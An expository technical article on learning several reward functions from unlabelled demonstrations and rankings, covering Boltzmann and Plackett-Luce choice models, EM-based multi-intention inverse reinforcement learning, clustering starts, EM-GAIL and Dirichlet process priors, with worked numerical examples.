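# Learning several reward functions from unlabelled behaviour and preferences, and acting on them with a mixture of policies

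## What a multimodal reward is, and why one reward function can fail

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do, or from which outcomes they prefer. It usually produces a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and assumes that a single such function lies behind all the data. A multimodal reward instead consists of several reward functions, each with a weight for its share of the data, and the learner has to recover both the functions and their weights from unlabelled records. "Multimodal" refers here to the several peaks, or modes, of a distribution. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), it means that the learner receives several kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

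### States, policies and rewards

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) introduces the standard setting with a robot that reaches for an object on a desk. A state s describes everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and the object. An action a is a control input to the robot. The next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. One run of the task is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

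The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step, positive when the hand gets closer to the object and negative when it knocks into something. The reward of a whole trajectory, R(ξ), is usually the sum of the rewards for its steps, but it doesn't have to be, since a person may judge a trajectory as a whole. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected R.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner receives demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories from someone who already does the task well, and looks for the reward function that this person was maximising. A machine can use this reward to work out its own policy when the expert is absent. A self-driving car can also use the inferred aims of other drivers to predict their next moves. Imitation learning is a related approach that copies the policy without inferring a reward. In its simplest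 form, behaviour cloning, a model learns to output the action that the demonstrator took in each state.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has no unique answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the feasible reward set, which is the set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. This set always includes the reward that gives every state and action the same score, which is useless because every policy is optimal under it. To rank the rewards in the set, most methods add a model of how people choose.

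### From choices to rewards

The usual model is the Boltzmann choice model. A person picks an option c from a set C with probability

P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. The formula is the maximum-entropy distribution under that constraint, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond it. The paper also shows that many kinds of feedback fit the same formula once the options the person chose from are specified.

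For a demonstration, the set is every trajectory that the person could have produced:

P(ξ | R) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)), summed over all feasible trajectories ξ′.

Nobody can list all of these in a task of realistic size, so methods approximate the sum. A variant models single steps instead, with the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking a and acting optimally from then on.

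For a comparison, the set holds just two trajectories, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | R) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))].

The probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. With β = 1, a trajectory whose reward is one unit higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three units higher, 95%.

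For a ranking, the person makes the choice repeatedly: first the favourite, then the favourite among what remains, and so on to the last. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use with β folded into the scale of R. If the person puts K trajectories in the order ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K, then

P(ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K | R) = Π exp(R(ξᵢ)) / [exp(R(ξᵢ)) + exp(R(ξᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(R(ξ_K))], where the product runs over i = 1, …, K.

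With K = 2 this is Bradley-Terry again.

The model is convenient but only roughly true. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful, because the learner then treats clumsy choices as accurate evidence of what the person wants. Demonstrations can also differ systematically from what people want. Bıyık cites a study in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. This is one reason to ask for comparisons as well as demonstrations, or instead of them.

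### Left or right of an obstacle

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. It applies behaviour cloning to the recordings, with a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles. If a left turn is −1 and a right turn is +1, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each, centring the curve at 0 minimises the squared error, so the car drives straight into the obstacle.

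The same thing happened in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), where a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 training demonstrations pushed the block to the left and half to the right. Behaviour cloning learned the average, so the robot pushed the block forward into the obstacle.

More data would not help, because the average lies between the left and right paths, where no path is safe. The two paths belong to different homotopy classes, meaning that one cannot be continuously bent into the other without crossing the obstacle. The number of left-right combinations doubles with each obstacle that a vehicle must pass. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026) count sixteen combinations for four obstacles, and point out that a neighbouring obstacle can close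 a gap and make the other side the better one.

The driver example needs only one reward function, with two peaks. A reward that penalises collisions and delay gives both sides a high score and the middle a low score, which is correct. The problem is a policy that can represent only one peak. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, by Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, describes the same problem in a path-planning task with many efficient routes, where a single-peaked policy fitted by maximum likelihood averages the routes into a poor one.

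### Three shelves and two opinions

The argument for learning several reward functions is that people can disagree about what a robot should do. Myers and colleagues have a robot put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is the usual place for fruit, but it is full, and the banana may push other fruit off. The top shelf has some room, but the household uses it for cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds only toys. People give different answers about where the banana should go, and nothing in the task makes any of those answers wrong.

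Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the users rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them bottom, middle, top. If we fit one Plackett-Luce reward to all the rankings by maximum likelihood, the top and bottom shelves receive equal scores by symmetry, and exp(R) for the middle shelf is √2 times as large as for either of the others. The fitted model therefore predicts that the middle shelf comes first in 41% of rankings, although no user put it first. A robot that maximises this reward puts the banana on the crowded middle shelf.

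The fitted reward gives each of the two observed rankings a probability of 17.2%, barely better than the 16.7% from guessing at random among the six possible orders. If the users had answered pairwise questions instead, they would have split evenly on every pair, and the fit would have given all three options the same reward.

The single reward cannot justify choosing the middle shelf as a compromise. Everybody ranks that shelf second, and a common second choice is sometimes what a household wants, but a group of users who all mildly liked the middle shelf and answered carelessly would produce exactly the same fitted reward. Bıyık describes the same confusion for comparisons. When a user's preference moves between two rewards, a method that fits one reward treats the movement as noise. More answers do not fix the problem either. In simulations by Myers and colleagues with two modes in the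 data, the typical error of a single-reward model stayed roughly constant as rankings accumulated.

### The mixture model

The alternative is a mixture. There are M reward functions, R₁ to R_M, called reward modes here and "intentions" in much of the IRL literature. Each has a mixing weight, α₁ to α_M; the weights are not negative and they add up to one. Each answer arises in two steps. Chance picks mode m with probability α_m, and then the person answers according to the Boltzmann model with reward R_m. The learner sees the answer and never sees m, so the probability of a ranking x in response to a query Q is

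P(x | Q) = Σ α_m P(x | Q, R_m), summed over m = 1, …, M,

where the last factor is the Plackett-Luce formula. The Bradley-Terry formula or the one for demonstrations can take its place. Myers and colleagues write each reward as R_m(ξ) = ω_m · Φ(ξ), a weighted sum of known features Φ of the trajectory, and the task is then to find every ω_m and every α_m. For the invented household, two modes with weights of one half each can bring the probability of both observed rankings as close to 50% as one likes.

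Labels would make the problem much easier. In the shelf example, one could sort the answers by preferred shelf and fit a reward to each group. Driving records are harder to label because it is unclear where timid driving ends and aggressive driving begins. Sorting by person leaves little data for each reward. It also assumes that each person has only one reward, but Myers and colleagues describe a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

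The idea is older than the work on rankings. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces it to 2011, when Babeş and colleagues grouped trajectories by their underlying reward and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a Bayesian treatment.

### Four situations behind similar data

At least four situations can produce a data set with several clusters. They call for different behaviour from the machine, but the clusters alone do not show which situation produced them.

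*Different people with different rewards.* This is the banana case. The weight α_m is the share of answers that comes from people of type m, which matches the share of people only if everyone answers equally often. A difference in skill can look like a difference in aim. Kim and colleagues study demonstrators who share one aim but fall short of it by different amounts. Given a declared upper limit on each person's shortfall, they keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. This is a sensible way to pool clumsy and expert operators, who share an aim. But if two users each put the banana exactly where they want it, one on the top shelf and one on the bottom, the method would keep only rewards that rate the two shelves equally, which neither user does.

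*One person whose aim changes.* The hurried driver is an example, and α_m is now a share of that person's episodes. If the aim changes only between episodes, and at random, the formula is the same as for a crowd. The aim may also change during an episode, so *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns a mode to each step of a demonstration rather than to the whole demonstration. Bıyık treats users whose preferences shift with recent events as a special case, in which the order of events carries information about the mode. Whether the aim changes between episodes or within one, the machine has to infer the person's current aim, because knowing who the person is is not enough to decide what to do.

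*One reward with several equally good solutions.* In the obstacle example, the driver does not care which side the car takes, so a machine that always goes left disappoints nobody, whereas one that always uses the top shelf disappoints half of the invented household. Ke and colleagues therefore argue that for many tasks it is enough to learn any one of the modes. Freymuth and colleagues want to keep them all, since a route that was open during training may be blocked later. The two positions are compatible, because one solution is enough as long as it remains available. In unlabelled answers, indifference and disagreement can both appear as an even split. Asking one person the same question several times would help to tell them apart, because only an indifferent person's answers vary.

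In the case of *one unknown reward*, a single person has a single stable aim, and the distribution over rewards represents the learner's uncertainty about it. Jeon and colleagues start from a prior belief P(R) and update it by Bayes' rule after each choice c, so P(R | c) is proportional to P(c | R) P(R). If the candidates are R₁ to R_M, the predicted probability of the first answer is Σ P(R_m) P(c | R_m). This is the mixture formula, but the weights P(R_m) are degrees of belief instead of shares of the data.

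The two models come apart at the second answer. For a series of answers x₁, …, x_n, with a fresh draw of the mode each time, the mixture gives

P(x₁, …, x_n) = Π Σ α_m P(x_t | R_m), a product over answers of sums over modes,

while uncertainty about one person gives

P(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ P(R_m) Π P(x_t | R_m), a sum over modes of products over answers.

Suppose a robot gives a weight of 60% to "top shelf" and 40% to "bottom shelf", and people name the shelf they want nine times out of ten. Under either model, the first answer is "top" with probability 58%. Suppose the first three answers are all "top". If they all came from one owner, the robot should be more than 99.9% sure that the owner wants the top shelf, and the next answer will be "top" with probability 90%. If each came from a random member of a household that is known to split 60 to 40, the probability that the next answer is "top"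 is still 58%.

A robot that is unsure what its only owner wants has good reason to ask, or to avoid actions it cannot undo, because a few answers will settle the question. In a household whose members want different things, asking a random member again will not settle the disagreement. The robot needs to find out whose banana it is holding, or have a rule for sharing the shelves.

Real systems usually face both problems at once, because the shares are also unknown. Myers and colleagues therefore keep a belief over the whole mixture, starting from a Gaussian prior on each ω_m and a uniform prior on the weights. With enough suitable answers, that belief can narrow almost to a single mixture, which may still describe a household split 60 to 40.

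## Sorting unlabelled demonstrations by the reward behind them

Recovering several rewards from unlabelled demonstrations is circular, because sorting the demonstrations requires knowing the rewards, which must themselves be fitted to sorted demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) handles this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure that starts from a guess and then alternates between sorting and fitting. Several newer methods keep this outline but change how it starts or how it fits each mode.

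### The likelihood and the two steps

There are N demonstrations, ξ₁ to ξ_N, and M reward modes. Each reward is again a weighted sum of known features, but here the features describe single steps: r_m(s, a) = ω_m · φ(s, a). In driving, they might indicate whether the car hits something or leaves the road. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the step-by-step Boltzmann model, so the policy π_m(a | s) of mode m is proportional to exp(β Q_m(s, a)), with β set to 0.5. They discount later rewards when computing Q_m, and assume that the demonstrator keeps making the same kind of noisy choice at later steps instead of acting optimally. This assumption makes the likelihood a smooth function of ω_m, so gradient methods can be used to increase it.

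The probability of a demonstration under mode m is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

P(ξ_i | r_m) = Π π_m(a | s), over the steps (s, a) of ξ_i.

Strictly, the product should also include the chance of each next state given the action. That chance is the same under every mode, so it cancels when we compare modes. The likelihood of the whole data set is then

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N) = Π Σ α_m P(ξ_i | r_m), a product over demonstrations of sums over modes.

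Maximising this directly is awkward because the sum over modes ties all the rewards and weights together. EM avoids the problem by replacing the missing labels with probabilities.

In the E step, the learner holds the rewards and weights fixed and computes the responsibility of each mode for each demonstration by Bayes' rule:

z_im = α_m P(ξ_i | r_m) / Σ α_k P(ξ_i | r_k), summed over all modes k.

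In the M step, it holds the responsibilities fixed and refits everything else:

α_m = (1/N) Σ z_im, summed over demonstrations, and

ω_m = the weights that maximise Σ z_im log P(ξ_i | r_m), summed over demonstrations.

The last line is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL on weighted data. A demonstration with a responsibility of 0.3 counts as three tenths of a demonstration. Each mode has its own maximisation, so a problem with M modes becomes M single-reward problems. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solve these by gradient ascent and call this refitting method MLIRL.

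The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, provided that the M step does its job. For any set of responsibilities,

log Σ α_m P(ξ_i | r_m) ≥ Σ z_im log [α_m P(ξ_i | r_m) / z_im],

and the two sides are equal when the z_im come from the E step. The E step therefore builds a lower bound that touches the true log-likelihood at the current parameters. The M step raises the bound, and the log-likelihood has to rise at least as much. The M step need not reach the top of the bound, since any improvement is enough.

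### One round by hand

Suppose a road has four forks, and each demonstration consists of four choices, left (L) or right (R). Each mode has its own probability of going left, which is the same at every fork. The starting guess for P(left) is 0.9 in mode 1 and 0.2 in mode 2. With β = 1, the reward for left in mode 1 is about 2.2 units higher than the reward for right, because ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. In mode 2, the reward for right is about 1.4 units higher. Both modes start with a weight of one half. The three demonstrations are LLLR, LLLL and RRRL.

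Under mode 1, the probability of LLLR is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729. Under mode 2 it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. The equal weights cancel, so the responsibility of mode 1 is 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0064) = 0.919. The same sum for the other two demonstrations completes the E step:

| Demonstration | Probability under mode 1 | Probability under mode 2 | Responsibility of mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
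| LLLR | 0.0729 | 0.0064 | 0.919 |
| LLLL | 0.6561 | 0.0016 | 0.998 |
| RRRL | 0.0009 | 0.1024 | 0.009 |

The responsibilities of mode 1 add up to 1.926, so its new weight is 1.926 / 3 = 0.642. To refit its P(left), we multiply the number of left turns in each demonstration by that demonstration's responsibility and add the results: 3 × 0.919 + 4 × 0.998 + 1 × 0.009, or about 6.757. Dividing this by the weighted number of choices, 4 × 1.926 or about 7.702, gives a new P(left) of 0.877. The same calculation for mode 2 gives 0.289.

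If we had sorted the demonstrations outright, with the first two in one group and RRRL in the other, the estimates of P(left) would have been 0.875 and 0.25. The estimate for mode 2 is higher than 0.25 because mode 2 keeps an 8% share of LLLR, which is mostly left turns. The likelihood of the data rose from 0.00067 to 0.00087. In the next round, the responsibility of mode 1 for LLLR drops to 0.896, and the estimates of P(left) become 0.872 and 0.302. The changes get smaller after that.

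In a real task, an action affects which states come next, so counting left turns is not enough. The learner has to solve a planning problem to compute Q_m every time it tries a new ω_m, and this refitting takes nearly all the computing time.

### Puddles and highway driving

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the refitting method alone before they put it inside EM. On a 16 × 16 grid with a single demonstrator, it earned more reward than six alternatives once it had 30 or more demonstrations. In a smaller example, on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, the method received one short path that reached the goal without crossing a puddle. The fitted reward ranked puddles below dry ground because a dislike of puddles makes this particular path more probable, although the path could also have missed them by chance, since many shortest paths lead to the goal.

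They then put two demonstrators on a 5 × 5 puddle grid, one who always walks around the puddles and one who ignores them. The learner received twelve unlabelled paths, five from the first demonstrator and seven from the second, and ran EM for ten rounds with five modes instead of two, to leave some slack. After one round, it had assigned the clear cases correctly. One path from the demonstrator who ignores puddles could have come from either of them, and EM gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider. By the end, the five modes had collapsed into two distinct policies and three copies. The copies did no harm here, but they mean that the number of fitted modes does not match the number in the data. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) instead uses a mixture that does not fix the number of modes in advance.

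A harder test used a simulated highway with three lanes, a strip of off-road ground on each side, and oncoming cars. One person drove in four styles. "Safe" meant avoiding collisions and staying on the road, "Student" meant avoiding collisions with leaving the road allowed, "Demolition" meant hitting every car while staying on the road, and "Nasty" meant hitting every car with leaving the road allowed. After EM had grouped the recordings, the learner received a new, unlabelled drive in the Student style and had to drive the same way.

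To recognise the style, it applies Bayes' rule to the new drive, as in the E step: P(m | ξ) is proportional to α_m P(ξ | r_m). It then combines the rewards into r′(s, a) = Σ P(m | ξ) r_m(s, a) and finds the best policy for r′. This policy has the highest expected reward given the remaining uncertainty about the mode, because the value of a policy is a sum of rewards weighted by how often it visits each state and action.

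Recognition can be fast because the learner only has to choose among rewards that it already has. In the example with four forks, after one round of EM, mode 1 has a probability of 0.642 before a new driver has done anything. One left turn raises this to 0.845, two to 0.943 and three to 0.980, since each left turn multiplies the odds by 0.877 / 0.289, or about 3. If the driver starts with a right turn, the probability drops to 0.236. The speed depends on how differently the modes behave in the situations that come up, so the odds don't change on a stretch of road where every mode does the same thing.

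Babeş-Vroman and colleagues plot the highway results as reward against driving time, for recordings of ten seconds to two minutes, and do not state a recognition time. They compare EM with a learner that uses only the new drive and one that fits a single reward to all the drives. EM made much better use of the data than either.

The first author's doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), repeats the test with a slightly different set-up, using three recordings of 60 steps in each style, five modes and five rounds of EM. Averaged over ten runs, EM with MLIRL lost 0.32 in value compared with a true Student policy, EM with a maximum-entropy method lost 0.44, and fitting one reward to all the recordings lost 1.45.

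The loss in the same test also depended heavily on the refitting method. Vroman put five other methods inside EM. Four had losses between 1.50 and 1.78, which is worse than not separating the styles at all, and the fifth had a loss of 1.37. The two successful methods both maximise a likelihood. This makes sense because the E step sorts demonstrations by their likelihoods, and a method that optimises something else can undo the sorting. The evidence is narrow, because one person acted out four exaggerated styles and only the Student style served as the test.

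### Why EM stops at poor solutions

EM starts from an initial guess, and no step lowers its objective. It stops when updating the responsibilities and rewards no longer changes them, which can happen at a bad solution as well as a good one.

The four forks give an extreme example. Suppose both modes start with P(left) = 0.5. Every demonstration is then equally probable under both, so every responsibility is one half. Both modes refit to the overall share of left turns, 8 out of 12, and EM makes no further progress. The likelihood is 0.00048, compared with 0.00087 after one round from the start with 0.9 and 0.2. A small initial difference between the two modes would be enough to avoid this particular failure.

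Other traps are harder to escape. With three groups of demonstrations and three modes, two modes may split one group between them while the third covers the other two groups with a single reward that compromises between them. Correcting this would require moving one of the duplicated modes away from demonstrations it already fits well, and the likelihood would fall along the way.

The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. However, in their *LiMIIRL* experiments, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that solutions with nearly the same likelihood differed greatly in how well they recovered the true rewards, so likelihood alone may not be enough to pick out the best run.

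### Clustering before EM

LiMIIRL, short for "lightweight multiple-intent IRL", chooses the starting point with little computation. It adds up the features along each demonstration, with the usual discount, to get a vector φ(ξ). For a drive, the vector might hold the kilometres on highways, on local streets and in each part of the city. It then groups the vectors, still without any planning, using a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, which puts each vector in the group with the nearest centre.

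Each group's share of the demonstrations becomes the starting weight of a mode. The mode's starting reward can come from running ordinary IRL on the group or from using the group's average feature vector directly as ω_m. With the second option, a group that spends much of its time on highways gets a reward that favours highways. EM then starts from these weights and rewards.

Snoswell and colleagues prove a result for the second option when the refitting method is maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories. Their main condition is that the modes are far enough apart in feature space. Take any typical trajectory ξ of mode k and use its features as a reward. This reward must score every typical trajectory of mode k at least d higher than every trajectory that mode k would not produce:

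φ(ξ) · [φ(ξ_a) − φ(ξ_b)] ≥ d, for every typical ξ_a of mode k and every ξ_b outside mode k.

The typical trajectories of a mode must also lie close together. Fewer than half of a mode's trajectories may be atypical, and these must still meet weaker conditions. Finally, at most a share δ of the demonstrations in each cluster may be atypical or come from the wrong mode, where δ is below one half.

Under these conditions, the theorem limits how far the first E step can move the responsibilities away from the clusters. For each demonstration, add up the absolute changes over all K modes, and then average over demonstrations. The result is at most

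ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1) / (B + K − 1),

where B grows roughly exponentially with the separation d and shrinks when the groups are spread out. With three modes, δ = 0.05 and B = 100, the limit is about 0.14, on a scale where 2 would mean that every demonstration had switched completely to another mode. As B grows, the limit approaches 2δ.

Snoswell and colleagues call such a starting point "ε-optimal", which is a stronger term than the theorem justifies. A small ε means that EM has almost stopped moving, but it doesn't directly measure the distance to the true rewards. The two identical modes at the four forks are useless, yet their ε is zero because their responsibilities never change. The LiMIIRL start is good because the clusters are assumed to match the modes already, and the theorem shows only that EM will not immediately spoil them.

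Snoswell and colleagues measured the distance to the true rewards directly in their experiments. They built random grid worlds in which an agent walks from the bottom row to the top through lanes of, for instance, water, dirt and grass. Each of three modes has one preferred kind of ground, where the penalty is 1 per step, compared with 10 on the others. They gave EM 100 unlabelled demonstrations and the correct number of modes, and ran the whole experiment 100 times.

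They used two measures of error. The first compares the learned grouping of demonstrations with the true one, and is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for a random grouping. The second is the value lost by acting on the learned rewards instead of the true ones. It pairs learned rewards with true ones in the way that makes this loss smallest, splitting the weights where necessary.

| Start | Rounds of EM | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Value lost |
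|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, then IRL on each | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, then average features | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| True labels supplied, no EM | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting from clusters cut the running time by about three quarters or more and the value lost by 45% when IRL set the starting rewards. Snoswell and colleagues report a 90% fall in grouping error, although the averages in their table give 77%. The likelihoods hardly differ. Most importantly, the learner without labels did about as well as the one with labels (last row). The value lost varies a lot from run to run, and the 95% intervals for the random start and the best clustered start just overlap.

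These grid worlds satisfy the separation condition fairly well. When Snoswell and colleagues made the agent's movements more random, so that the groups overlapped, every method got worse, but k-means still gave the best start. Even then, it beat a clustering method that allows partial membership, and it also worked with modes of very unequal size. With up to six kinds of ground, a gap appeared between the clustered start and the learner with labels.

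On real data, the gain was mainly in speed. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three modes to taxi routes in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments. Starting from clusters with IRL on each took 68 minutes, against 198 minutes from a random start. Starting from average features took 243 minutes, which they attribute to poor separation between the groups. The likelihoods were again similar, and so were most of the learned rewards. With every start, a preference for higher speed limits accounted for 85% to 90% of the drivers. The drivers' true aims are unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether any start found better rewards.

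### Demonstrations that fit several modes

LiMIIRL works best when each demonstration clearly belongs to one mode, but this is often not the case. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of a driver with three possible destinations. All three routes follow the same road up to the first exit, so the driver's behaviour before that exit doesn't reveal the destination.

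EM on whole trajectories handles this case without special treatment. Steps that are equally probable under every mode multiply all the likelihoods by the same number, which cancels in the responsibility. The steps after the exit identify the mode, and the whole drive, including the shared part, then counts towards it. If an entire demonstration fits all the modes equally well, it gives no information about which mode it came from. Its responsibilities are then the mixing weights, and the M step divides it among the modes in those proportions.

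The difficulty arises in larger problems, where the learner has no model of how actions change the state and cannot compute P(ξ | r_m). A common solution for a single reward is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from those of the learner's policy. The policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator takes for the demonstrator's. InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two equivalent methods from 2017, extend this to several modes. The policy receives a mode number as an extra input, and it earns a bonus when another network can guess this number from the state and action. The reward for a pair is

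−log(1 − D(s, a)) + λ log P(m | s, a),

where D is the discriminator's estimate that the pair came from the demonstrator, P(m | s, a) is the estimated probability of the policy's current mode and λ sets the size of the bonus.

On a shared road, this bonus works against good imitation. If a pair belongs equally to n modes, the best possible guess gives each mode a probability of 1/n, so the policy's bonus is λ log n lower than for a pair that belongs to one mode. With three destinations, the policy loses about 1.1λ at every step before the exit, even if it drives exactly as the demonstrator did. Bighashdel and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which all the networks have reached their optimum.

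EM-GAIL brings back the E and M steps. The E step estimates responsibilities with a neural network. The M step trains a discriminator that also receives the mode, so it compares the policy in each mode only with demonstrations of that mode, weighted by responsibility. The policy gets no bonus for making its mode recognisable, and in the ideal case the reward of a well-imitated pair does not depend on how many modes share it. Unlike the 2011 method, EM-GAIL assigns a responsibility to each state-action pair rather than to each whole demonstration. A pair on the shared road therefore stays divided among the three destinations, whatever the driver did later.

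Bighashdel and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated robots with two to four modes, such as moving forwards, moving backwards and standing still. Plain GAIL, which learns only one reward, failed whenever there was more than one mode. With two clearly different modes, the other methods performed almost equally well. On a two-legged running robot, InfoGAIL assigned 99.9% of the state-action pairs to the right mode and EM-GAIL 99.8%. With three modes, InfoGAIL dropped to 79.5% and EM-GAIL only to 96.5%. The gap was largest for a robot arm that had to reach one of four coloured balls, where InfoGAIL assigned 52.4% correctly and EM-GAIL 96.8%.

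A driving simulation with two destinations varied only the overlap between the modes. The experiment measured separability by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the state-action pairs and scoring how well it recovered the modes, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect recovery. InfoGAIL imitated well until separability fell below about 0.2, while EM-GAIL's performance hardly changed. The results support the argument about the bonus, but the demonstrations came from trained policies rather than people, the learner was given the correct number of modes, and each experiment ran only four times.

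### Students' choices in a tutoring system

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* applies the same idea to records of university students using a computer tutor for probability. Students can solve each problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked example. Some mainly want to learn and others want to finish quickly, so the same choice in the same situation can reflect different aims. Nobody has labelled the students by aim.

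MLIRL would need a model of how a student's knowledge changes after each choice, and no such model is available. Experimenting on students to build one would be slow and ethically doubtful. The dissertation therefore uses EM-EDM, which replaces the refitting step with energy-based distribution matching (EDM). EDM uses only stored records and looks for a policy under which states and actions occur as often as they do in those records. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had already noted that a policy can replace the reward weights inside EM, because the E step requires only the probability of each demonstration.

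EM-EDM handles more than 140 features with continuous values, while an earlier EM method for students' choices could handle only 17 features with a small number of discrete values. With as few as 24 demonstrations, EM-EDM predicted students' choices better than four other imitation methods and two reinforcement learning methods. Predicting choices is easier than recovering the rewards behind them, since different rewards can lead to the same choices. But one can check predicted choices without labels, which isn't possible for the taxi drivers' rewards.

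The dissertation also reports a classroom trial with 104 undergraduates. Students chose their own problem formats, and a policy trained with EDM on the choices of 244 earlier students intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. These students scored higher on the final test than students whose problem formats followed a fixed scheme designed by experts. After adjustment for initial test scores, they also did better than students guided by a reinforcement learning policy trained on 2,716 earlier students. The classroom policy came from EDM without the mixture, so the trial did not test whether sorting students by aim improves their learning.

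## Finding how many reward modes there are

EM requires the number of modes to be chosen in advance, but a researcher who records fifty drivers usually doesn't know how many different aims they have. Let K be the chosen number of modes, and K* the number that actually produced the data.

### Too few modes or too many

If K is smaller than K*, at least two aims must share a reward, which becomes a compromise like the one that sent the banana to the middle shelf. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, show this with two drivers on a simulated five-lane road. The aggressive driver cuts in front of other cars after overtaking them, and the evasive driver stays as far from them as possible. A single reward fitted to 25 drives in each style produced a driver who was neither aggressive nor evasive. The likelihood was about 10⁻¹¹,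 compared with 0.0015 when each style had its own reward.

If K is larger than K*, the learner may split one aim between several modes. Each reward is then learned from fewer demonstrations and is less accurate. EM can sometimes avoid this by leaving the extra modes almost empty or making them copies of each other, as it did in the puddle world.

A few surplus modes can help. Choi and Kim simulated three drivers with different rewards on a three-lane highway. With the correct number of modes, K = 3, EM found only 2.2 groups on average, and acting on its rewards lost 4.53 in value. With K = 6, it found 3.1 groups and lost 0.89. The averages are rough, but the likely explanation is that when two of only three modes start in the same group, another group is left without a mode. Rajasekaran and colleagues had two driving styles, and EM with K = 2 often put every drive into one cluster.

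### Why the likelihood always favours more modes

Running EM with several values of K and keeping the one with the highest likelihood doesn't work for finding the number of modes. A model with K + 1 modes can match any model with K modes by giving the extra mode a weight of zero, so the best achievable likelihood never falls as K grows. It usually rises, because the extra mode can fit noise in the data.

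Suppose a driver has no preference and tosses a coin at each of four forks. Four drives come out as LLLL, LRLR, RLLR and RRRR. The true model has one mode, with a probability of one half for each turn, and gives these drives a joint probability of 0.000015. A model with two equally common modes, one that goes left 74% of the time and one that goes left 26% of the time, gives them 0.000032. The wrong model therefore makes the drives about twice as likely, although there is only one mode.

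Testing on held-out demonstrations would expose some of these accidents. But the learner would have to repeat the whole fit, including the planning, for every candidate K, and set aside data that may already be scarce.

### The Dirichlet process and the Chinese restaurant

A Dirichlet process avoids choosing K by allowing an unlimited number of modes but penalizing each new one. It is a probability distribution over mixtures, defined by a base distribution and a concentration. The base distribution describes which rewards are plausible before we see any data. The concentration κ (usually written α, which already stands for the mixing weights here) controls how readily new modes appear. Each draw from the process is an infinite list of rewards with weights, but a few rewards usually hold most of the weight, so many demonstrations share the same one.

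We can derive the rule for a single demonstration from an ordinary mixture with K modes. Give the weights a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter κ/K for each mode, and average over all possible weights. If n_m of the other N − 1 demonstrations belong to mode m, the next one belongs to it with probability

(n_m + κ/K) / (N − 1 + κ).

Now let K grow without limit. The term κ/K vanishes for each occupied mode, but there are so many empty modes that their shares still add up to a fixed amount:

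P(join mode m) = n_m / (N − 1 + κ)

P(open a new mode) = κ / (N − 1 + κ).

This is the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each one joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one with probability proportional to κ.

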